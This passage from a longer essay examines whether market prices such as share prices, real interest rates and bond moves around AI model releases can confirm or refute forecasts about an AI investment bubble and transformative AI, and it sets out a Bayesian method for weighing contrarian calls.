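A bubble warning can be correct but come far too early to be useful. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the Nasdaq's dot-com bubble to April 1995, two months earlier than the older method, and they count this as an advantage. The index was then below 900. It rose above 5,000 in March 2000 and never again fell to its April 1995 level, even at the bottom of the crash in 2002.

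The most serious limitation is that an explosive price may reflect explosive profits. Wang and Chen, who review these methods but run no tests of their own, suggest applying them to the price-to-sales ratio, or to the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value. If a company's share price and sales both quadruple, the ratio stays flat and the test does not signal a bubble. However, estimating fundamental value requires assuming a return, which brings back the joint-hypothesis problem.

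A shortage also makes the price-to-sales ratio unreliable. Micron's prices and profits rose because memory was scarce, and some of its sales may be temporary, since customers often order more than they need when they fear running out. If investors treat those sales as permanent, the shares could be much too expensive while the ratio looks normal. A forecaster would learn more about Micron's value from the opening dates of new memory factories than from any test of its past share prices.

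The physicist Didier Sornette and his group make the boldest claim for spotting bubbles from price patterns. Their method looks for prices that accelerate towards a particular date while swinging up and down ever more quickly. *Bubbles for Fama from Sornette* (2021) reports that the resulting indicator identifies bubbles in advance and predicts very well when they will end. Wang and Chen are more cautious, because small changes in how a model is fitted can change the answer, and loosely fitted models give false alarms. Researchers could easily test the claim as Fama proposes, by publishing the dates beforehand and counting misses as well as hits.

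None of these methods works for private AI developers, where Wang and Chen think a bubble is most likely. The tests need hundreds of market prices, but a private company may set a new price only once or twice a year, when it raises money.

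## Which forecasts about AI can a market price contradict?

Private AI developers have too few market prices for anyone to test whether they are in a bubble. A more basic problem with many forecasts about AI is that no asset's value depends closely on them. A price can contradict a forecast only if the asset's value depends on whether the forecast is right.

Suppose a share will be worth $120 if a company opens its data centres on time and $80 if it doesn't. Ignoring risk, a price of $110 means investors think the company has a 75 per cent chance of opening them on time, because (110 − 80) ÷ (120 − 80) = 0.75. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20 per cent disagrees with the market.

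Another company's share will be worth $101 or $99, depending on the same data centres. A price of $100.50 also implies a 75 per cent chance of the higher value. But if unrelated news lowers the price by a dollar, the same calculation gives 25 per cent, so nobody can learn much about the data centres from this share price.

| Forecast | Assets that depend on it | How direct is the link? |
|---|---|---|
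| One company's profits will disappoint | Its shares, and options on them | Strong: shareholders own the profits, though the discount rate also moves the price |
| AI revenue will fall short | Shares in AI companies, neoclouds' debt | Moderate: costs and competition decide who keeps the revenue |
| Companies will build far fewer gigawatts by 2028 than they plan | Shares in chipmakers, turbine makers and data-centre owners; electricity for later delivery | Weak: a shortage helps some owners and hurts others |
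| AI will make the whole economy grow much faster | Long-term inflation-linked government bonds | Moderate for extremely fast growth, weak otherwise |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | The same bonds | Weak: nobody collects after extinction, and fear of a smaller disaster can push yields the other way |

### Why share prices don't count gigawatts

Shareholders receive profits, which depend on the amount of capacity and on the profit from each gigawatt. If investors value an industry at $10 trillion and pay 20 times its profits, they expect it to earn $500 billion a year. Several futures fit:

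- 50 GW earning $10 billion each
- 100 GW earning $5 billion each
- 200 GW earning $2.5 billion each

A forecaster who expects 50 GW of data centre capacity and one who expects 200 GW could both think the price is right, if the first expects enough extra profit on each gigawatt. That is plausible, because a shortage of capacity raises that profit.

A forecast for 2028 also concerns only a small part of a share's value, about 5 per cent in the earlier valuation of Nvidia.

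Comparing two companies' share prices helps a little. If investors expect a shortage of sites, Microsoft's shares should rise relative to Nvidia's, as they did after the Texas election. But the price of memory and competition between chipmakers also affect the comparison. A contract that paid $1 for every gigawatt of data centre capacity opened in the United States in 2028 would be far more useful. If it traded at $20, a forecaster who expected 12 GW would be contradicting the market and could bet against it by selling the contract.

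### The argument from interest rates

The most developed attempt to infer a forecast about AI from a market price uses government bonds. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider AI that either raises world economic growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction. They argue that expecting either would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people have little reason to save if they expect to become rich or die. Since these rates were low, investors either did not expect such AI soon or were badly wrong.

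The argument rests on a formula for the rate at which people are willing to lend:

r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, out of impatience and because they may not live to see it.
- g is the yearly growth of their consumption.
- γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its worth to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the worth of an extra dollar.

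To derive it, let an extra dollar be worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. Lending a dollar for a year costs the lender C^(−γ) today. A year later the lender gets back e^r dollars, discounts them by e^(−ρ), and values each at (Ce^g)^(−γ) because consumption has grown. The lender is indifferent when

C^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ) × (Ce^g)^(−γ)

Dividing both sides by C^(−γ) leaves 1 = e^(r − ρ − γg), so r must equal ρ + γg.

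With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Extinction risk raises ρ. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year of extinction, a lender must be promised $1.11 to expect $1 back, which adds about 11 percentage points to the rate.

The American 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. In a post soon afterwards, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much various beliefs about AI should add to it. They assumed a 15 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction and an 85 per cent chance that it would bring 30 per cent growth.

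| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The smaller chances add so little to interest rates because the loss is spread over 30 years. If transformative AI arrives, the bond's repayment will be worth almost nothing to its owner, who will be either dead or very rich. A 20 per cent chance of that over the life of the bond lowers its price by about a fifth, or only about 0.7 points a year over 30 years. (The table's figure is higher because the chance keeps growing after 2043.) Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI likely within ten years, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

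The same formula shows why share prices are a poor gauge of expected growth. Suppose dividends grow with the economy, γ is 2 and ρ is 1 per cent. Raising growth from 2 to 5 per cent then raises r from 5 to 11 per cent. By the earlier formula for a growing income, the market's price falls from 33 to 17 times next year's dividend. If γ is 1 instead, the higher growth and the higher rate cancel out and the multiple does not change. Faster growth can therefore make shares more or less expensive relative to dividends, depending on γ, which nobody can measure well.

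Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth, and that real rates rose with forecasters' expectations of growth. But the bond data cover only a few decades, during which growth and interest rates both drifted down, and no country in the sample grew at close to 30 per cent.

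### Can anyone profit from expecting transformative AI?

Critics reply that a forecast affects prices only if somebody can profit from it. Suppose an investor is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2036 and sells 30-year bonds short. The investor profits when other people come to agree, because yields then rise and bond prices fall. If that happens in 2033, the investor has three years to enjoy the money. If it doesn't happen until 2036, the investor will be either dead or so rich that the profit no longer matters.

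A believer could instead save less and spend more. The world saves about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what it produces. If 10,000 wealthy believers each spent an extra $1 million a year, world saving would fall by 0.03 per cent. Tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before interest rates moved much. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, adds that nobody pays a financial analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent.

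Chow and colleagues think that the short sale fails only if AI arrives very suddenly and investors ignore the signs until then. They also argue that it would be strange for professional investors to overlook such a large mispricing. American government debt in private hands was worth about $17 trillion, and its price falls by about 4 per cent for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates were 3 points too low, the debt was overpriced by about $2 trillion, with roughly half of that overpricing in bonds with more than ten years to run.

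Their other suggestion, borrowing, does not require anyone else to change their mind. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of human extinction next year, and who can borrow $10 without interest, expects to repay $5 on average. This answers the claim that a believer has no good trade, but it is a weaker answer to the point about scale, because few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at anything near the government's rate.

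Companies can move interest rates by borrowing to invest rather than by saving less. Halperin made this point in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), citing a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. The six largest data centre builders plan to spend $785 billion in 2026, which is about 2.6 per cent of world saving and roughly 80 times as much as the 10,000 believers could withdraw.

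The critics are right that a few well-informed traders cannot correct long-term interest rates as they might correct the price of orange juice. Real rates mostly reflect what ordinary savers expect and what large borrowers plan to do. AI shares are also a more obvious bet than interest rates for an investor who expects powerful AI and expects to keep his property afterwards. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most savers do not expect 30 per cent growth, but poor evidence of what the best-informed investors think.

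### What happened to bonds when new models came out

If investors expect AI to speed up growth, good news about AI should raise real yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields fell instead. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields on government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after it.

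To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 per cent of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For a window of 30 days, the figure was 13 per cent, which is too high to be convincing.

They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases with good news about AI progress. Chance alone would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time in the shorter window and 4 per cent of the time in the longer one.

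With γ at 2, the interest-rate formula implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions total 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

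One is that the people who set bond prices may expect to lose from AI. The g in the formula is the growth of their own consumption, which need not match the economy's. If they expect to consume 1 per cent less each year, then with ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1 the real rate is zero, however fast the economy grows. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model along these lines in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and the prospect of this raises interest rates beforehand.

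AI might also make rich people richer, and if they save most of the gain, interest rates would fall. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, proposes that faster growth could instead improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed around the releases, which gives this explanation little support.

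Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that the kind of growth matters too. If AI mainly brings new products, such as a treatment for ageing, people may want more money in the future, even though they will be richer, and may save for that now.

The 30 releases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because sixteen of the dates fall in 2025 and the 30-day windows overlap so much that a typical trading day belongs to more than one. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares responded clearly, which is odd if the releases told investors something important about AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that bond yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody has established what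 they conclude from it.

### Why are real yields so high in 2026?

The American 30-year real yield reached 3.05 per cent in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government resumed selling inflation-protected 30-year bonds in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). The record is 4.40 per cent, from the first period of sales between 1998 and 2001. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63 per cent to 2.92 per cent in the ten days to 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

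The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and July 2026. In Chow and colleagues' model, investors would demand a rise of that size if they came to see slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the model also gives a rate of 2.8 per cent with no chance of transformative AI, so a yield of 3 per cent could equally mean that investors expect almost nothing unusual. Chow and colleagues consider the change in the yield more informative than its level, though many other things changed over the same period.

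AI may have raised bond yields through borrowing, even if nobody expected extraordinary growth. Robertson (2026), in the Reuters article *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Robertson reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year by mid-August.

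In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) uses national figures for saving and investment to argue that the American budget deficit is to blame for high long-term yields. In November he added that the AI sell-off after the elections had essentially no effect on those yields (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*). If AI borrowing was keeping yields high, he argued, worries about permits should have lowered them. The sell-off is a weak test because it lasted only two days, and a delay to some data centres need not change how much their builders will borrow over 30 years.

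War and government policy also move yields. By July, the 30-year real yield had risen 0.55 points since the start of the war between the United States and Iran, according to *Real Yields Surging* (Econbrowser, 2026). In August the American Treasury announced that it would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points, according to *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026). That fall was almost as large as the average change in yields when a new AI model is released.

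So many things affect the real rate that only a very large change in expected growth would stand out. If investors expected growth of 5 per cent instead of 2 per cent for ten of the next 30 years, average growth would be 1 point higher, and so would the real rate (with γ at 1). A war and a budget deficit could easily produce or hide a change of that size. If investors were sure of 30 per cent growth for those ten years, the real rate would be more than 9 points higher. Halperin similarly said in the Mercatus Center interview that interest rates are evidence against growth of 10 to 30 per cent any time soon, but that a rise to 5 per cent would be hard to detect.

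### When "the market disagrees" is a fair objection

Someone who answers a forecast about AI by pointing to a price should be able to show four things:

1. Some asset would be worth noticeably more or less if the forecast were true, and we know which.
2. That difference is large compared with everything else that moves the price.
3. People who know about the subject can bet on it, and can collect while the money is still useful to them.
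4. The forecast gives odds clearly different from those the price implies.

A prediction that Nvidia's profits will collapse next year easily meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fourth if the forecaster thinks a collapse is likely, because the October price reflected an expectation that profits would grow.

A near-certain forecast of 30 per cent growth within ten years meets the first two, unless Maresca's later model is right about who sets bond prices. It only partly meets the third. A forecast that gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2043 fails the second, because the half point it would add could not be distinguished from the effects of wars, deficits and bond purchases.

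AI share prices can't show that the forecast of a 38 GW power shortage at American data centres by 2028 is wrong, because a shortage could raise or lower the value of most AI shares. If the forecaster also predicts that Nvidia or CoreWeave shares will fall as a result, that prediction can be compared with their prices.

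## How should a contrarian forecast be weighed against the market?

A contrarian forecast contradicts what market prices imply or what most informed people believe. Someone who predicts that CoreWeave's shares will halve by a certain date, for example, disagrees with the people whose trades set today's price. Those traders have also read about turbines and grid connections, and some have better data. Their disagreement is therefore evidence against the forecast, though it isn't obvious how strong.

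### What someone else's estimate is worth

Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if their new estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of all situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's evidence divides this set into parts, and her estimate is the same number, q₁, in every part, so the average over the whole set is q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives an average of q₂. The set has only one average, so q₁ = q₂.

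Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. If one gets heads and the other gets tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

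With more tosses it gets harder, because someone who has seen one head in four tosses will also say 1/3. In general the estimate is (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2), so the same number can rest on very little evidence or a great deal. Consider a forecaster who has seen three heads in four tosses and so believes 2/3, then meets someone who says 1/3:

| Tosses behind the other person's 1/3 | What the forecaster should now believe |
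|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 35% |

The price of a heavily traded share is most like the bottom row, where the forecaster has real evidence but should still end up close to the market. If the hundred tosses already included the forecaster's four, the right estimate is 1/3. Somebody who has read about the turbine queue in a newspaper is in roughly this position.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They add that Aumann's theorem needed many strong assumptions. People may start from different beliefs, and they rarely know each other's estimates, know that the others know theirs, and so on without end, as the theorem requires. Aumann observed that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily", perhaps because each suspects the other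 of systematic bias. The theorem is even harder to apply to share prices, because they often don't reveal any particular estimate of what will be built.

### Who takes the other side of the bet?

Someone who sells a share because of a power shortage needs a buyer, and the buyer's willingness is a warning. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed how far this reasoning goes. Their numerical example works well as a bet on a data centre. Ann and Ben are considering an even bet of $1 on whether it will open on time. There are five possible situations, and both know how 100 such cases would turn out:

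| Situation | Opens on time | Opens late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 20 |

Ann can't tell situation A from B, or C from D. Ben can't tell B from C, or D from E. The true situation is C, so Ann knows only that it is C or D. In those two situations combined, 20 of 30 data centres open on time, so she wants to bet on an on-time opening. Ben knows only that it is B or C, where 20 of 30 in total open late, so he wants to bet against her. Each thinks the chance of winning is two in three.

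But suppose the situation were D. Ben would know only that it was D or E, and that Ann would recognise E and refuse to bet on punctuality there. If she were willing to bet, he would infer that it was D, where most data centres open on time, and turn the bet down. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she knows that if Ben accepts, the situation must be C, where the odds are even. Ben can reach the same conclusion by reasoning about Ann's choices, so neither will bet if they dislike risk at all.

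Milgrom and Stokey proved that this holds generally. If traders' only reason to trade is new private information, and they agree on how to interpret it, then no trade can take place that everyone expects to benefit from. They also showed that once prices have adjusted, each trader can ignore his own information, because the price change contains everything he needs.

People trade constantly in real markets, so some of the assumptions must be false. A pension fund sells shares to pay pensions, and an index fund buys them when a client sends it money. Two engineers can read the same report on electrical transformers and draw different conclusions. Traders also don't all believe that everyone else is rational, and Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticises the assumption that they do. A bubble caller who sells Nvidia may well be selling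 to someone who has no opinion about electricity. On a stock exchange, though, the caller can't see whether the buyer is an index fund or a specialist who has just visited the data centre sites.

Milgrom and Stokey ended by asking why anyone would gather information that they cannot profit from. The same puzzle led Grossman and Stiglitz to conclude that prices must be slightly wrong.

If everybody deferred to the market price, it would no longer be a reliable guide. Suppose 100 analysts independently estimate a company's value, each with a typical error of 20 per cent. The average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only 2 per cent, because the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent estimates. If 99 of them copy the first, the average will typically be wrong by 20 per cent. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing an estimate based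 on their own research and betting on a second estimate that also allows for the market's view.

### Where outsiders can know better

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *Inadequate Equilibria* about when to trust one's own judgement over established institutions. According to MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, he calls a market efficient if even clever people should distrust their own sense that something in it is mispriced. He would not expect to predict a 5 per cent move in Microsoft's shares, because too many able people are paid to predict such moves.

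Yudkowsky treats markets differently when their assets are hard to sell short. If a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 foolish buyers, prices can be far too high, and nobody can short the houses to bring them down. An outsider may see this but be unable to profit from it, so Yudkowsky calls the market inexploitable even though its prices are wrong. Start-up shares are also hard to short, so an amateur may be right that a venture capital firm has overpaid.

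Institutions can go wrong in the same way if nobody gains by correcting them. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its governors received no bonus for a stronger economy, and no outsider could take over the job. In 2013, under a new governor, the bank began creating much more money. Growth picked up to 2.3 per cent, and Japanese shares rose. Yudkowsky admits that he picked a favourable example, and one good year could have had other causes. By his own account, investors had also already allowed for the bank's bad policy, so he was siding with the market against the officials rather than beating the market.

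This account gives little reason to trust anyone who claims to know Nvidia's value better than the market does, but more reason to trust people who doubt a developer's announced gigawatts or a county's timetable for permits. Developers gain from announcing large plans, and hardly anybody earns money by correcting them.

In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky estimates that a person might substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge, after years of work, no more than twice in a lifetime. He thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts is much easier, just as guessing which of four runners will win a race is easier than winning it yourself. He also recommends betting real money. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted, and says that losing taught him to trust physicists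 more.

A bubble caller who relies on other people's research can claim to be choosing which expert to trust. But turbine experts mostly disagree with one another about turbines, and they may have no special skill at judging whether the market has underestimated the queue to buy them.

### How famous calls turned out

The best-known bubble call, from December 1996, was phrased as a question. In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, Greenspan (1996) asked how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*, the phrase came from Shiller, who used it as the title of a book published in March 2000. Jeremy Grantham, an asset manager known for identifying past bubbles, announced an "epic bubble" in American shares in January 2021 and called AI a bubble in March 2024. In June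 2024 Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, argued that AI was too expensive and not useful enough to justify what companies were spending on it.

| Call | Measured by | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan and Shiller, December 1996 | S&P 500 with dividends | +32% | +101% | +65% |
| Shiller's book, March 2000 | S&P 500 with dividends | −17% | −39% | −11% |
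| Grantham, January 2021 | S&P 500 without dividends | +26% | +26% | +86% |
| Grantham on AI, March 2024 | Nasdaq | +9% | due in 2027 | due in 2029 |
| Covello on AI, June 2024 | Nasdaq | +13% | due in 2027 | due in 2029 |

The figures for 1996 and 2000 use monthly average prices. Grantham's five-year figure uses the S&P 500's close of 6,932 on 24 December 2025 (FRED, *S&P 500*), 12 days short of the full five years.

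Shiller had much the same worry in 1996 and in 2000. His call failed at all three horizons if measured from his 1996 warning but succeeded at all three if measured from his 2000 book, so his admirers and critics can both quote accurate figures.

The verdict on Greenspan's warning depends as much on the index as on the date. R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* uses the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, which shows technology shares tripling in the three years after the speech and losing the whole gain by September 2001. By the end of that year they were about a third higher again, and in February 2009 they were 21 per cent below their level at the speech. The broader S&P 500, with dividends, was still 50 per cent ahead in September 2001, or about 34 per cent after inflation, so the warning would have seemed right that month only for technology shares, not for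 shares in general.

Greenspan's worry was reasonable, but acting on it was expensive. Siegel recalled a decade later, in *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered*, that the Dow Jones index had more than doubled in the four years before the speech. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, calculates that American shares returned another 114 per cent before the peak in March 2000. By then, $100,000 left in shares would have grown to $214,000, compared with about $117,000 in cash earning 5 per cent a year. An investor who had moved to cash had to wait for the low of October 2002 to come out ahead, and staying out for good would have been a far worse mistake. The S&P 500 closed at 737 on 2 January 1997, according to StatMuse, and was more than nine times as high by the end of 2025.

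Grantham's 2021 call is easier to judge because he gave a date. He guessed that the bubble would last until early summer at the longest, but the S&P 500 kept rising until the following January. In October 2022 it briefly fell about 4 per cent below its level when he wrote. A call aimed only at the most speculative shares would have looked much better, because ARK Innovation, a fund of such shares, had lost roughly three-quarters of its value by the end of 2022.

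Covello was more careful than his reputation suggests. He guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses for AI did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. The 18 months ended in December 2025, when the S&P 500 set a record despite investors' worries about an AI bubble, as San Mateo Daily Journal's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 12/11/2025* (2025) reported. By then important uses had appeared, above all in writing software. He was wrong about the technology, but his reasoning about investors went untested because it applied only if such uses did not become more apparent. He also advised clients to stay invested in the companies supplying AI infrastructure, because bubbles can take a long time to burst, and Nvidia rose 22 per cent over the following year. People who quote him as a reason to sell Nvidia usually leave this advice out.

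Both AI calls looked right for a few weeks in April 2025, when the Nasdaq fell to 14 per cent below its level at the time Covello spoke. But President Trump's new tariffs caused the fall, so it was not evidence for Covello's argument, which had nothing to do with tariffs.

There are too few of these calls to estimate a success rate, and they are famous partly because of what happened afterwards. They show how easily a forecaster who doesn't specify an asset and a date can find some measure by which the forecast came true.

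### Is talk of a bubble evidence of one?

In a Bank of America survey of fund managers, the proportion who thought AI shares were in a bubble rose from 41 per cent in September 2025 to 54 per cent in October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that autumn that the significance of such views depended on who held them. If people who worked in AI were unusually likely to see a bubble, that would be a bad sign, because they might know something others didn't. When he polled his readers, 42.5 per cent of those working in AI saw a bubble, almost the same as the 41.7 per cent among the others.

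Readers of one newsletter are a poor sample, but the test was sensible. Talk of a bubble is evidence of overpricing to the extent that it would be rarer if prices were reasonable. But people also talk about bubbles whenever prices have risen quickly, and between the end of August and the middle of October, AMD's shares had risen 47 per cent, Micron's 61 per cent and IREN's 157 per cent. Suppose there is loud talk of a bubble in 80 per cent of booms that are overpriced and in 60 per cent of those that aren't. An investor who saw a 30 per cent chance of overpricing should then raise that estimate only to 36 per cent after hearing the talk. Even this increase is too large if the fund managers who see a bubble have already sold, because prices would then already reflect their view.

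Mowshowitz also found most of the arguments for a bubble remarkably weak, and took this as some evidence against a bubble. He reasoned that so much discussion should have turned up a good argument if one existed. One reader objected that true and false ideas alike attract bad arguments, and that the arguments people happen to see are not a fair sample. The objection is right about social media, where striking claims spread faster than careful ones. Mowshowitz's inference is safer for someone who has looked for the best case for a bubble and still found it weak.

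He also gave about a 25 per cent chance that the Nasdaq would fall 20 per cent and stay down for six months within the next few years. By his count, falls like that had happened about five times in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in any three years is 26 per cent, so his estimate for the AI boom was about what history alone would suggest.

### Six questions to ask

A reader who meets a contrarian forecast about AI shares can put it through these questions:

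1. **What will happen, to which asset, by when?** "Nvidia will close below $100 before the end of 2027" is a forecast. "The AI bubble will pop" is not one yet.
2. **What does the price already imply?** Options can give a rough answer. Suppose a share costs $100, a one-year put at $62 costs $3.40 and one at $58 costs $2.60. Buying the first and selling the second costs 80 cents and pays $4 if the share ends below $58. This puts the chance of a fall of about 40 per cent at roughly 0.80 ÷ 4, or 20 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because investors pay extra for protection against a crash.
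3. **What do investors lack?** It could be a fact, such as an unreported delay, or a piece of reasoning, such as how several delays combine.
4. **Why do they lack it?** A good answer might be that the company is small, the fact took weeks to collect, or short selling is difficult. "Investors are greedy" is a poor answer, because greedy investors would like to profit from the fact too.
5. **What do base rates and the forecaster's record suggest?** About half of the industries that doubled within two years later crashed, so a forecast of a crash after such a rise needs less support than one made in quiet times. The record should include every call, with its date. By Elfenbein's account, Shiller's CAPE ratio had shown American shares as overpriced for almost all of the previous 25 years. A warning that is on before every crash but also on 90 per cent of the rest of the time should hardly change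 anyone's mind.
6. **What bet does the forecaster hold?** A bet shows that the forecaster believes the forecast, though it also gives a reason to exaggerate. Having no bet is a milder mark against a forecaster than it seems, because short selling can ruin someone who is right too early, and even Burry kept changing his positions. Forecasters who don't want to trade can bet on the physical facts instead, at odds agreed with someone who disagrees.

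### Counting only the new reasons

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The combined ratio for several independent pieces of evidence is the product of their individual ratios.

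Take an invented neocloud that has promised investors 2 GW of working data centres at 12 sites by the end of 2027. The claim is that it will have less than half of that running. Suppose that analysts' forecasts and the share price together suggest investors see a 30 per cent chance of this, or odds of 3 to 7. A forecaster offers three reasons for thinking it likelier:

| Reason | Likelihood ratio by itself | How much investors already allow for | Ratio that remains |
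|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine makers are taking orders for 2031 | 2 | all of it | 1 |
| Morgan Stanley's shortfall estimate has risen | 1.5 | nine-tenths | 1.04 |
| Eight of the 12 sites have no transformers | 5 | none | 5 |

The last column raises each ratio to the power of the fraction that investors have not yet priced in. If that fraction is 0.1, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^0.1, or about 1.04. The formula is a rule of thumb and the fractions are judgements, but it is correct at both extremes. A reason that is fully priced in gets a ratio of 1, which changes nothing, and a completely new reason keeps its original ratio.

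- All three reasons at full strength: 3/7 × 2 × 1.5 × 5 = 6.4, or 87 per cent.
- Only what is new: 3/7 × 1 × 1.04 × 5 = 2.2, or 69 per cent.
- Without the visits to the sites: 3/7 × 1 × 1.04 = 0.45, or 31 per cent.

A forecaster who multiplies the market's 30 per cent by the full weight of every reason counts the turbine queue twice, because the queue helped to produce that figure. Someone who knows only the two public reasons should barely move from the market's estimate, however alarming those reasons are.

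### A vague call and a precise one

The claim that AI shares will crash because there isn't enough power for the data centres doesn't specify a company or a date. The shortage has been public since at least November 2025, and the claim gives no reason to think that investors have overlooked it. A shortage would also raise the profits of companies whose data centres are already running. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the claim should barely change the listener's odds.

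A forecast that the Nasdaq will suffer a long fall of 20 per cent, with no date given, will probably come true, and the forecaster will then be able to claim to have seen it coming. If such falls happen about once a decade, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent over the next ten years and 86 per cent over the next 20.

Now suppose the forecaster who visited the sites writes: "This neocloud will have less than 1 GW running at the end of 2027, and by March 2028 its shares will have fallen at least 40 per cent from today's price of $100." The forecaster lists the eight sites without transformers and the date of each visit, explains that the company is too small for large funds to pay for such visits and that its reports give only a total for all 12 sites, and discloses having bought puts. Anybody can check most of this within weeks by visiting a site or asking the company.

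This call deserves a hearing, but the 69 per cent applies only to the construction delay. The shares might hold up if customers agree to wait, or fall for another reason. Suppose the chance of a 40 per cent fall is 45 per cent if the company misses its target and 9 per cent if it doesn't:

- With the market's 30 per cent chance of a miss: 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 9% = about 20 per cent.
- With the forecaster's 69 per cent: 0.69 × 45% + 0.31 × 9% = about 34 per cent.

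If a contract that pays $1 after such a fall costs 20 cents, it is an excellent bet for someone who trusts the site visits, because to them it is worth 34 cents. It will still lose about two times in three. If the shares don't fall, the number of transformers at those eight sites will therefore be a better guide than the share price to whether the forecaster should be trusted next time.
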